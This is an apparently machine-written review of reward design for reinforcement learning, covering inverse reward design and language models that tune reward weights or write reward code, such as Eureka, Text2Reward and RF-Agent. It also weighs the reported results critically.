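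In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), a reward learned for the Lunar Lander task still trained a generally good policy after the researchers added wind, although some landings failed.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a numerical search on two grid-world tasks to tune bonuses for four events: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. On a third task, agents trained with the task reward and these bonuses learned to solve it reliably in 4 of 20 seeds, while agents trained with the task reward alone did so in none. A hand-designed reward specific to the right key and the locked door succeeded in all 20. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the reward found by search may have given its door bonus for the wrong door.

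Metoyer then returned to one of the original tasks and added an action that let agents collect the bonuses without earning them. With the same reward, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents trained without bonuses had averaged 0.286, though with different seeds.

The total bonus could not exceed about 0.64 per episode, and agents without the free action already collected 0.592, so the action could add little reward. It did let agents collect the bonus without touching a key or door. Late in training, they used it on only 7.9% of steps, less often than they would have by choosing at random, and their behaviour was still fairly random overall. This looks more like a loss of guidance than a settled habit of exploiting the action.

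None of these experiments retuned the old reward after the change and measured how much performance recovered. Even Afonso and colleagues, who were concerned about stale weights, tested their method on a single racing task that did not change.

### A written reward as evidence of intent

An agent could instead treat its reward as incomplete. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour there:

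P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[return under w*])

Here w̃ is the written weights, w* is the weights that express what the designer wants, and M̃ is the original environment. The expectation E is taken over the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, and β sets how skilled the designer is assumed to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*, given w̃.

In the racing example, every penalty from 55.6 to 4,500 makes careful driving best in the original game. Good behaviour in that game therefore can't show whether the designer's true penalty is the 60 they chose or, for example, 300. After the boost, a penalty of 300 would still favour careful driving, but 60 would not.

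Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target and preferably stay off the grass. The original map had no lava, so the weight on lava had no effect there, and the written reward gave no information about what that weight should be. On new maps with 5% lava, the robot considered a range of plausible weights and chose a route that did well under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

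The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava feature. The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The researchers simulated the designers, so the experiments don't show how well the assumption fits real people's mistakes. The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that might be good. A car trained this way might avoid the new speed boost, which the studio presumably wants it to use. The method also has to solve a planning problem during inference, which is hard in a complex game.

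Trying a reward in more environments can remove some of the uncertainty earlier. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the system treats them as evidence of a single aim. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a setup by He and Dragan in which the system looks for an unusual environment where the written reward fails, so the designer can revise the reward. A trial with the speed boost would have ruled out every penalty below 166.7, including the 60 that looked right on the original track.

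## How can a language model tune the weights of an existing reward?

If an agent misbehaves because its reward weights favour the wrong behaviour, someone has to propose new weights, train the agent with them, study the result and repeat. Afonso and colleagues, from Electronic Arts and KTH in Sweden, had a language model, OpenAI's o3, propose the weights. The model supplied four numbers per round, while the features and the training algorithm stayed the same.

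### One round of tuning

1. The designer describes the wanted behaviour in ordinary words. In the racing experiment, the car should drive as fast as possible without falling off the track.
2. The language model reads this request along with a description of the reward, and returns a weight for each feature.
3. PPO trains the car on the resulting reward.
4. The trained car drives 50 test episodes on each of five seeds, 250 in total.
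5. A program counts how the episodes ended and adds these statistics to a record of all earlier rounds.
6. The language model reads the whole record and proposes the next weights.

The language model has to guess how the car drove from statistics alone: the shares of episodes that ended in a full lap, off the road or out of time; the average speeds; and the number of steps a successful lap took. It can use the record of earlier rounds to compare each change of weights with the results that followed. The researchers ask it to return to a more successful round if the latest change made the results worse.

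### What the prompt contains

In the first prompt, the researchers describe the game and ask the model to act as a research engineer at a games company. The prompt includes the reward as a single line of text, with a weight of −0.1 for leaving the road and 0.1 for each of the other features. The researchers warn the model that these weights are placeholders and not a guide. They also tell it to return only the same line with new numbers, so the designer gets no reasons for the weights.

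Most of the prompt is an expert-written guide to the four features, with advice on adjusting each one:

| Feature | Advice to the model |
|---|---|
| Speed | Use a positive weight for fast driving, and a lower or negative one for cautious driving |
| Leaving the road | Make the weight more negative when staying on the road is critical; the game often multiplies this penalty when it ends the episode |
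| Lateral position | Stay between −1 and 1, because weights near either end teach the car to drive on the very edge of the road |
| Alignment | Raise the weight when the car has to follow a particular path, and lower it when alignment matters less |

This guide contains much of the specialist knowledge that tuning requires. Nobody could tell from the lateral feature's name, for example, that its weight also determines the lane. An expert has to write the guide only once per set of features, which saves work if the studio retunes often. But a new feature needs a new entry, and an update that changes how an existing feature behaves can make the guide's advice out of date.

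The researchers also tell the model to give a weight of 0 to any feature the request does not mention. This is meant to stop the model from adding its own preferences. If a designer asks only for fewer collisions between cars, the model should not adjust the penalty for hitting a fence.

The rule can cause problems when a feature is there to help the agent learn. A designer who wants a fast car that stays on the road has no reason to mention alignment, yet the human expert in the same study found that cars trained without it never completed a lap. This feature is named stayOnTrackReward in the game's code, so a model could reasonably treat it as part of the request. If the name had been less helpful, a model that followed the rule strictly might have removed the feature.

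### The model's results and the expert's

The first set of weights from o3 produced a lap in 12.4% of test episodes. After one round of feedback, the figure was 73.6%.

| Weights from o3 | Laps completed |
|---|---|
| First proposal | 12.4% |
| After 1 round of feedback | 73.6% |
| After 2 rounds | 62.0% |
| After 3 rounds | 72.4% |
| After 4 rounds | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 80.4% |

A human expert tuned the same reward by hand, keeping the speed weight at 1 and the lateral weight at 0 throughout. After the first round, the expert raised the alignment weight from 0 to 1, and from the third round on changed only the penalty for leaving the road. The figures below come from the researchers' example of the feedback prompt, which includes a history of rounds that matches the expert's run.

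| Round | Alignment weight | Off-road weight | Laps completed | Left the road | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0% | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 13.6% | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 1 | −10 | 66.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 1 | −20 | 66.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| 5, run A | 1 | −50 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| 5, run B | 1 | −100 | 26.0% | 22.0% | 52.0% |

The expert's first cars mostly ran out of time, and the few that left the road averaged only 19 km/h. Rewarding alignment got the cars moving, but most then drove off the track. Increasing the penalties fixed this, but after the last doubling, half the episodes ran out of time and more cars left the road than before.

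One likely explanation for the collapse is that an untrained car constantly leaves the road, so with a large enough penalty it may learn to drive slowly or stop before it learns to steer. The statistics fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Cars that finished the lap took about the same time with either set of weights, averaging 855 steps with o3's final weights and 850 with the expert's best.

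### How reliable are the racing results?

The paper calculates its confidence intervals by pooling all 250 test laps as though they were independent, but laps driven by the same policy tend to succeed or fail together. In the expert's third round, 66% of laps succeeded, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across seeds. Pooling the laps gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points, while treating each seed as one observation gives about ±33.

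The results also differ widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. Only one set of five results fits the mean and standard deviation of the expert's second round: 27, 5, 2, 0 and 0 laps out of 50. For the expert's best weights, the only set that fits is 50, 50, 49, 49 and 36.

The 61-point improvement after o3's first round of feedback is probably real. If o3's results varied across seeds as much as the expert's did in rounds 2 and 3, the standard error of the difference would be about 16 points. The later changes, a fall to 62.0% and then a rise to 80.4%, are much less certain because differences of this size could easily come from variation between seeds. The evidence therefore doesn't support the abstract's description of consistent improvement across iterations.

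The expert's best result was 13 points higher than o3's, but with five seeds that difference could be luck too. Both figures are also the best of six, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good the weights are.

All six of o3's percentages correspond to a whole number of laps out of 250, so they appear to come from a single pass through the loop. Another pass might start with a better or worse guess. Several passes would also show how much the statistics helped, because some of the first improvement might have come from just having a second try.

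The reporting also has two discrepancies. The abstract gives the starting success rate as 9%, but the results table gives 12.4%. One entry in the printed history also disagrees with the results table, possibly the fourth, which repeats every statistic of the third even though the penalty had doubled. Neither affects the main finding, but the second makes it harder to tell how the car responded between penalties of 10 and 50.

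The 9% figure also appears in a thesis by Afonso, so it may come from an earlier version of the experiment. The thesis covers four tasks in two environments, navigation and racing. It compares the feedback loop with a zero-shot version, in which the model proposes weights once and gets no statistics. Afonso reports that the zero-shot weights could produce meaningful behaviour and that feedback consistently improved it. The thesis abstract gives figures only for racing, where the first proposal rarely produced a completed lap.

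Afonso and colleagues present automatic retuning after a game changes as a benefit of their method, but their racing task never changed. A direct test would start with weights that work, update the game, and retrain the agent to confirm that the weights no longer work. The language model would then retune them, and the researchers would compare its results with an expert's and with those of tuning from scratch. The test could also show whether it helps to give the model the record of earlier tuning, which contains useful lessons about the features but statistics from the old version of the game.

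### Recovering from a badly wrong weight

In the closest test of recovery, *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes one weight 500 times too large and counts how many rounds a language model needs to repair the reward. The environment stays the same, so this tests recovery from bad weights without the other complications of a game update.

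The task involved several simulated vehicles collecting data from sensors. The vehicles had to avoid collisions, stay inside a boundary and reach sensors before too much data overflowed, while using little energy. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, first wrote a separate piece of reward code for each requirement. Once these worked, it chose their weights.

The model first estimates how large each term of the reward usually is. Suppose the energy penalty averages 40 per step and the reward for serving sensors averages 0.5. With equal weights, the energy penalty is 80 times as large as the sensor reward, and the vehicles may learn to stay still to save energy. Weights of 0.025 for energy and 2 for sensors make both terms average 1. These weights are only a starting point, since the designer may care more about one requirement than another.

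The model then works with five sets of weights at a time:

1. The system trains an agent on each set.
2. A language model condenses the training logs into a short written summary.
3. The model reads the summary and decides, for each weight, which of the five sets to start from and whether to raise, lower or fine-tune it.
4. It combines promising changes from different sets. If one set reduced overflow and another stopped collisions, a new set can include both changes.
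5. In a separate prompt, the model writes out the next five sets.

Xie and colleagues borrowed mutation and crossover from genetic algorithms, which randomly change candidate solutions and combine the results. In their method, the language model uses the training summary to choose the direction of each change. They ran each version five times and recorded the average number of rounds it took to meet the user's requirements.

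| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without log summaries | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced by the model | 0.4 | | |
| Not balanced | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Energy weight 500 times too large | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

When nothing was badly wrong, the balancing step left little or no searching to do. An average of 0.4 search rounds with the reported standard deviation of 0.49 means that three of the five attempts needed no search and the other two needed one round.

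With the inflated energy weight, GPT-4o correctly identified that the agents were saving too much energy. It first changed the weight by a factor of five, then took larger steps, and then smaller ones once less data overflowed. The smaller GPT-4o mini varied its step sizes less and needed more rounds. The log summaries may also have helped, but with five attempts each, the difference between 5.2 and 6.4 rounds is too small to be sure.

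Dividing a weight by five in each round reduces it 625-fold in four rounds, which is enough to correct the 500-fold error. A simple rule that kept reducing the right weight would therefore take about as long as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's contribution was identifying which weight to reduce and when to stop.

Xie and colleagues modelled a comparison system on Eureka, in which a language model rewrites the entire reward. The system received whole reward functions with their training summaries, and it tuned the weights badly. It changed them in small steps and tended to raise other weights at random when it should have lowered the energy weight. Raising the other weights can work in principle, because only relative sizes matter, but the model has to raise all of them together.

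Tuning the weights also cannot fix a feature that measures the wrong thing. When the researchers reversed the sign of the collision penalty, so that it rewarded collisions, a Eureka-style system only adjusted the weights, even after being told in a prompt that the code contained errors. A language model found the mistake by checking each piece of code against its requirement in a separate step.

Each round tests five sets of weights, so 5.2 rounds mean about 26 training runs. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a two-page summary that reports the same results from the same models, so the evidence for this method is still five attempts per setting on one task.

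### Letting an agent run the experiments

Newer language models can do more of the work between proposals. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, used Anthropic's Claude in a coding tool that let it edit files, launch training runs and read the logs. Over more than 70 experiments, Claude tuned rewards for a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk over rough ground at a commanded speed. People chose the broad topics, such as which training methods to try, and Claude decided most of the details.

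Early robots made little progress because penalties for poor posture and rough movement cancelled the reward for following the commanded speed. Claude reduced the penalties. It later added four reward terms copied from publicly available code, including rewards for a diagonal gait and moving the left and right legs symmetrically. Its first penalties in that round were too harsh, and the robot's body hit the ground in every episode. Claude got its best results up to that point with more moderate penalties and stronger rewards for gait and speed tracking.

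Claude then changed weights one at a time and combined the changes that helped, which mostly brought small improvements. The error in the robot's speed fell from 0.29 to 0.271, then to 0.266 when Claude combined a weaker gait reward with stronger penalties on height and orientation. A heavier penalty on irregular foot timing reduced it to 0.263. Two more rounds of tuning brought no further improvement, although repeated runs with the best settings reproduced the result.

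The study also shows why a tuner should not judge weights by total reward. Higher weights on speed tracking increased the total but made the tracking worse. Doubling a positive weight can raise the return even if the robot moves exactly as before. Khandelwal and Gupta report that the average reward rose from around 7 to 116.3, but the reward function, terrain and training method also changed. The speed error is a better measure because its definition does not depend on the weights.

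Even a separate measure has to come with an explanation of what it means. In the racing game, an episode that ran out of time was a failure. For the walking robot, running out of time meant that the robot had stayed up for the whole episode, so a rate of 97% was a good result. But robots trained with another method also survived most episodes, by standing still. A tuner given only the survival rate could not have distinguished walking from standing still.

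Access to the code also let Claude look for problems outside the reward. Many early runs froze before they finished. After trying several explanations, Claude found that the physics simulator tended to hang on terrain with boxes or stair-like shapes. A loop that can return only new weights could not have fixed this. The evidence comes from a single project, with no comparison against an engineer or a simpler search, so it shows that an agent can do the work but not how efficiently.

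### Changing weights during training

These systems normally finish a training run before they propose new weights. A designer might prefer to change the instruction while an agent is still training, especially if a run takes days. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) tested mid-training changes with teams of agents in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and found that they can ruin a policy that was learning well.

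A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, turns an instruction such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage" into five weights between 0 and 5. In Simple Spread, a task where three agents must each cover a different landmark, the features measure:

- how close each agent is to a landmark
- how well the team covers all the landmarks
- whether agents are too close to one another
- how spread out the team is
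- how fast the agents move

The model has no feedback loop and sees no statistics. It only translates the instruction, which takes about 200 milliseconds.

Keddouri and colleagues use the weights to build a potential, Φ(s) = Σ_k w_k f_k(s), and add potential-based shaping to the task's own reward instead of putting the weights directly into it. With fixed weights, the shaping cannot change which policy is best, so an instruction such as "avoid collisions" may help the team learn by guiding exploration but cannot make it value safety more than the original reward does. A designer who wants a different style of play needs to change the underlying reward.

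The training algorithm, QMIX, stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Each stored step includes its reward, so if the reward weights change, the buffer still contains rewards calculated with the old weights.

Suppose the only feature is coverage, and the team raises it from 0.4 to 0.6 while its weight is 5. Without discounting, the shaping reward is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The weight then drops to 1, and in a later episode the team lets coverage fall from 0.6 back to 0.4, for a shaping reward of −0.2. If the weight had stayed fixed, the two rewards would sum to zero, but an algorithm that learns from both stored steps can treat the round trip as a gain of 0.8.

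Keddouri and colleagues describe four ways in which changing weights can cause harm:

- The shaping terms no longer cancel, so the guarantee that the best policy stays the same is lost.
- The replay buffer mixes rewards from different sets of weights.
- The reward changes faster than the agents can adapt to it.
- The algorithm's estimates of future reward become unstable, because the targets it learns from keep moving.

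In Afonso and colleagues' experiments, the weights changed only between episodes, so the shaping terms still cancelled within each episode. The first problem could therefore arise only when the algorithm combined experience from different episodes, as in the coverage example. PPO, the algorithm they used, largely avoids the buffer problem because it collects fresh experience for each update and then discards it.

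The researchers compared four ways of training. One used no shaping. Another asked the language model for new weights before every episode, which they chose as an extreme case. The other two tried to keep the weights more stable. One froze them for long phases of training, and the other moved them gradually, using

w_new = 0.2 × w_proposed + 0.8 × w_old

They trained each version for 100,000 episodes on five seeds. The other two tasks were a foraging game, where agents have to cooperate to pick up food, and a small StarCraft battle. The table gives average success rates.

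| Weights | Simple Spread | Foraging | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Frozen in phases | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Gradual changes | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

In Simple Spread, agents given new weights every episode succeeded less than 20% of the time on all five seeds. In the foraging game, agents without shaping almost never found food, and any of the three shaping methods solved the problem. The researchers suggest that constantly changing the weights does the most harm when agents can already learn reasonably well without shaping. This is plausible, but they tested only one task of each kind, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

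The replay buffer also cannot fully explain the severe collapse, which seems to depend partly on something specific to QMIX. The researchers repeated Simple Spread with VDN, a simpler algorithm that uses a replay buffer too. Success was 75.2% with new weights every episode and 80.0% without shaping, a small difference given standard deviations of about 11 points.

The gradual method covers 90% of a change in about 11 episodes, which is almost immediate in a run of 100,000. It therefore does little to slow a real change of instruction, and the 5,000-episode buffer still fills with old rewards. But it is good at averaging out differences between the model's successive outputs for the same instruction. Those differences may have caused much of the damage. If so, querying the model once per instruction and reusing the output would be a simpler fix.

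The choice of 0.2 also needs more testing. In a trial with one seed, final success was 42.0% with 0.1, 86.0% with 0.2 and 85.0% with 0.5. Slower changes may not always be safer, since 0.1 did worse than 0.5. Another possible remedy is to store the feature values with each step, so that the program can recalculate old rewards whenever the weights change. Keddouri and colleagues did not test this or compare the language model's weights with a fixed set chosen by hand. They acknowledge that fixed weights would plausibly have solved the foraging task too.

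They also tried giving new instructions to a team that had already finished training. Ten instructions produced exactly the same success and collision rates while the policy was frozen, as expected, because a frozen policy does not use the reward. They then resumed training for 5,000 episodes with one of three instructions: rush to the landmarks, avoid collisions or coordinate as a team. The success rate fell from 80% to between 0% and 0.5% in all three cases.

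Keddouri and colleagues conclude that changing the reward late in training destabilises the agents. But the reward weights stayed fixed during each of these runs, and in the main experiments the shaping was only about 5% as large as the task's own reward. Resuming training may itself have caused the instability. A run that resumed with the original weights would help separate the two explanations. Until someone tries that, starting a new training run for each new set of weights is safer.

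## How can a language model write the reward function itself?

Tuning weights cannot make up for a missing feature, such as one for the spectators on the road in the earlier racing example. A language model that writes the reward function as code can add that feature if the game's code exposes the spectators' positions. The model also sets how each feature responds to the state, for example whether a penalty starts suddenly or builds up.

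This freedom makes mistakes easier. A reward program can crash, refer to a variable that doesn't exist, or run without errors and reward the wrong thing, whereas any four numbers give the Electronic Arts car a reward that runs.

### A reward program for the racing car

Suppose a designer asks for a car that drives fast without leaving the track. Each episode lasts 60 seconds, or less if the car leaves the track. A language model might write this:

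```python
import math

def compute_reward(progress, edge_distance, off_road):
    # progress: metres gained along the track since the last step
    #           (negative if the car drives backwards)
    # edge_distance: metres from the car to the nearest edge
    # off_road: True if the car has left the track

    # Drive fast: pay for distance along the track, not for speed,
    # so that driving in small circles earns nothing.
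    fast = 1.0 * progress

    # Stay on the track: a mild warning that grows near the edge.
    # The 0.5 sets how close to the edge counts as close.
    near_edge = -0.3 * math.exp(-edge_distance / 0.5)

    # Leaving the track costs as much as 20 metres of progress.
    left_track = -20.0 if off_road else 0.0

    total = fast + near_edge + left_track
    return total, {"fast": fast, "near_edge": near_edge,
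                   "left_track": left_track}
```

A car that gains 1.5 metres in one step earns 1.49 if it is two metres from the edge of the track and 1.32 if it is 25 centimetres away. The agent therefore gets a slightly lower reward as a warning before it leaves the track. On the step where it leaves, it earns −18.8.

A weight-tuning loop could change the 1, the 0.3 and the 20, but not the 0.5 or the exponential curve, and it could not replace speed with progress. The program also returns each part of the reward separately, which helps in working out why training failed.

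Whether the program is right depends on when episodes end. If the game ended each episode at the finish line, every complete lap would earn the same total progress before discounting, and the reward would barely favour fast laps. The model can only avoid this mistake if its prompt includes the rule for ending episodes.

### Language to Rewards: filling in a template

An early system at Google DeepMind stopped halfway between tuning weights and writing features. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, use a reward of the form

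R = −Σ_i w_i n_i(r_i(s, a, ψ_i))

Here r_i measures how far the robot is from a target ψ_i, such as a body height of 0.7 metres, and n_i turns that gap into a penalty. Researchers write each r_i by hand, and the language model, GPT-4, chooses the targets ψ_i and weights w_i.

A language model can write the reward function in two steps. Given an instruction such as "make the robot dog stand up on two feet", GPT-4 first fills in a written template of possible movements, with details such as the torso pitching up by 90 degrees and its centre being 0.7 metres high. Given a second prompt, it then turns this description into calls to ready-made reward functions.

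A motion planner simulates sequences of actions, sends the robot a good one and plans again at the next step, without training a policy. Users can therefore see the effect of an instruction almost immediately and correct it. They taught a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk in four instructions.

The researchers tested the system on 17 tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for a robot arm with a dexterous hand. It reliably solved 90% of them, compared with 50% for a system in which the model wrote code that called a fixed set of skills. Without the template, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but left out a reward for moving the hand to the handle.

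Someone has to write a new template for each type of robot, and the reward can't change partway through a task. The planner also needs a model of the physics that it can simulate quickly. Yu and colleagues say that designing rewards reliably from scratch is an important next step.

### Text2Reward: writing dense code

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an expert first describes the environment as a short set of Python classes, listing for example the robot's gripper, the objects and their positions. GPT-4 then writes a dense reward function from this description, the instruction and some helper functions. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero.

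On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, policies trained on this code did about as well as or better than policies trained on expert-written rewards. The researchers also trained two simulated robots to perform six behaviours that had no expert reward, including a front flip and waving a leg. They judged the videos themselves and reported success rates of 94% to 100% over 100 rollouts each.

Language to Rewards worked on only two tasks from one of the two manipulation benchmarks, partly because its ready-made functions treat an object as a single point and so describe objects like office chairs poorly.

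Code can also reward different things at different stages of a task, such as approaching a cube, grasping it and lifting it. When the prompt included one expert reward from a similar task, GPT-4 tended to copy its use of if-statements to separate the stages. Without an example, it usually added all the stage rewards together, which often worked less well. But the example could also mislead GPT-4. On one door-opening task, the reward it wrote with an example left out how far the door had moved.

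Text2Reward relies on a person to improve a reward program that runs but trains badly. The person watches the trained policy and describes what went wrong. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of this feedback raised success from zero to almost 100% when the starting program was good, but helped much less when it was poor. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, without looking at the code.

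### Eureka: testing many programs

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the person in this loop with a fitness metric and many training runs. The system takes as input a description of the task, the environment's source code without its reward, a language model and a program that computes the fitness metric.

1. Put the task description, the environment code and some general advice on writing rewards into a prompt.
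2. Ask the language model for 16 reward programs, each written independently.
3. Train a policy on every program that runs, and measure its fitness.
4. Select the program with the highest fitness in this batch.
5. Summarise its training in text. The summary lists the fitness and the value of each reward component at regular points during training.
6. Add the selected program and its summary to the prompt, and ask for improved versions.
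7. If this program is also the best so far, save it.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until there have been five batches, then return the saved program.

Writing 16 programs at once protects against faulty code. If only a quarter of programs ran, the chance of all 16 failing would be 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. In practice, the first batch contained at least one working program on every task.

The summary in step 5, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, helps the model find the part of the reward that needs changing. Suppose the racing program's `fast` component rises throughout training, but `left_track` stays at −20 per episode. The car is getting faster but still leaves the track every time, so the model might strengthen the warning near the edge. The prompt also advises the model to rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes, shrink one that is much larger than the others, and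 start again if success stays near zero.

The average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6% when the model saw only the fitness metric, without reward reflection. Revising programs also worked better than writing more of them. Two batches of 16 beat a single batch of 32, although both required 32 training runs.

### What Eureka needs, and how well it did

The environment code has to expose the variables that a good reward would use. Eureka extracts only the parts that define the state and the actions, so a rule about when episodes end may be missing from the prompt. Training also has to be fast, because each search tries 80 programs and the researchers ran five searches per task, for up to 400 programs. They used Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can make training up to a thousand times faster.

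For many games, the hardest requirement to meet is the fitness metric, because a quality like "drives like a professional" is hard to compute, unlike distance covered. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that methods like Eureka typically depend on coarse signals such as success rates. Later systems, including one for the racing game *Gran Turismo*, have a model judge the behaviour instead.

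Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the researchers who created the tasks. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The results section reports that it matched or beat them on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of 20 two-handed manipulation tasks. Those 24 tasks are also 83% of the total, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties.

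The comparison was fair to the human-written rewards in one respect, because the training settings were chosen to suit them. This matters because a reward can do well with one algorithm and badly with another, as Booth and colleagues found. But Eureka also selected its reward programs under those settings, after as many as 400 attempts, and nobody recorded how many versions the human designers had tried.

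Starting from a human-written reward helped on every task the researchers tried it on, even when that reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them. This fits the Hungry Thirsty study, where people could rank the conditions sensibly and still write a bad reward.

### Later searches

Eureka revises the best program of the latest batch, even if an earlier batch contained a better one. It also relies on the language model to choose both the structure of the reward and its numerical values. Most later systems are designed to fix at least one of these weaknesses.

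**Separating structure from numbers.** *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of reward programs and evolves their structure, while a separate process fits their parameters. It combines programs by exchanging parts of their code and tunes the parameters using preferences, according to *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On a range of robot control tasks, Li and colleagues report better rewards than those from earlier systems or human designers, and a more efficient search. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* also separates structure from parameters, on the grounds that language models alone are poor at numerical optimisation.

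*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) also evolves a population of reward programs, but human judgements can replace the fitness metric. These judgements give each program an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Later studies use an automatic version of REvolve as a baseline.

**Searching a tree.** Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every program in a tree, where each branch leads from a program to its revisions. To decide which program to revise next, RF-Agent gives each one a score:

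score = Q + λ(√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v)

Q is the fitness of the program and its revisions, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The square-root term is larger for programs the search has visited less often (N counts visits). v is based on the language model's own rating of how promising the program looks. The factor λ starts at 0.4 and shrinks to zero.

Suppose a parent has 24 visits. One of its revisions has a Q of 1 and 16 visits, and another has a Q of 0.95 and 8 visits. Ignoring v, their scores at the start are 1.25 and 1.31, so the search picks the revision with fewer visits. When λ has fallen to 0.1, the scores are 1.06 and 1.04, so the search picks the one with the higher Q.

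The model then writes eight new programs from the chosen one. Some change its structure or its numbers, some borrow parts from other high-scoring programs, one draws on the history of the branch, and one has to be as different as possible.

**Reusing modules.** MLREF stores individual reward components, called modules, instead of whole programs. Each module has a name, a description and its own code. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous collection.

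MLREF sets the weights by combining the language model's assessment with the correlation between each module's reward and the agent's fitness during training. This correlation can mislead, because the reward from a smooth-steering module might rise as a car improves even if the improvement comes entirely from another module.

**Assigning roles.** *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prompts one language model to play three roles. The Explorer looks for unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious repairs and the Evolver combines good reward programs. All three draw on the five best programs found so far. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 programs in the second batch and none by the fifth.

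### Better search or more training?

The last three studies gave every method almost the same number of training runs, so extra runs don't explain the reported gains. On the Isaac Gym tasks, each method tested 80 reward programs, except MLREF, which split 81 across three separate searches and kept the best result. For ten two-handed tasks, Gao and colleagues raised the limit to 512 for every method.

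However, one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, has a large influence on the averages. The studies rescale each score so that training directly on the fitness metric scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the human reward succeeded on the cabinet task only 11% of the time and the fitness metric 4%, so every extra seven percentage points adds a full point to the score. The last column below shows the averages recalculated from the published results without this task.

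| Study | Method | Average score | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |
| Chang and colleagues | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Liu and colleagues report that MLREF improves on the best baseline by 25.2% on these tasks. About nine-tenths of that improvement comes from the cabinet task, and Eureka has the highest average on the other six. On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF's average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 66.4% for Eureka, but MLREF was the best method on only two of them.

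RF-Agent and R²E still lead when the cabinet task is excluded, but by a smaller margin. Better search seems to help most when the language model is weak. With the cheaper GPT-4o mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.25 on the six other tasks and Eureka averaged 0.83, a much larger gap than with GPT-4o.

The error bars in these studies understate the uncertainty. They show how much the results vary when several policies train on the same final reward, but a second search might have found a different reward. The ranking of the methods also differs between studies. RF-Agent clearly beat Eureka in its own study, but Eureka did slightly better on the two-handed tasks in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which used a different language model and fewer programs.

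Besides using a tree, RF-Agent differs from Eureka in having the model describe its idea before it writes the code and correct the description afterwards. Removing both steps reduced the score by 20% on a running task and 35% on a task where a robot hand turns an object. On the running task, RF-Agent also used about three times as much input text as Eureka, so giving both methods the same training budget doesn't equalize their use of the language model.

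The choice of language model can matter more than the search method. On three tasks, MLREF kept 73% of its performance on average without its collection of modules. It kept only 41% when it had the modules but used the older GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. When the language model set the weights by itself, MLREF kept 64%, which supports fitting them separately.

More training runs help as well. Chang and colleagues varied the number of programs that R²E could test:

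| Programs tested | Running speed | Object turning | Opening a pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.08 | 19.07 | 60% |
| 40 | 6.57 | 20.93 | 75% |
| 80 | 7.26 | 23.45 | 90% |
| 120 | 7.98 | 24.40 | 95% |

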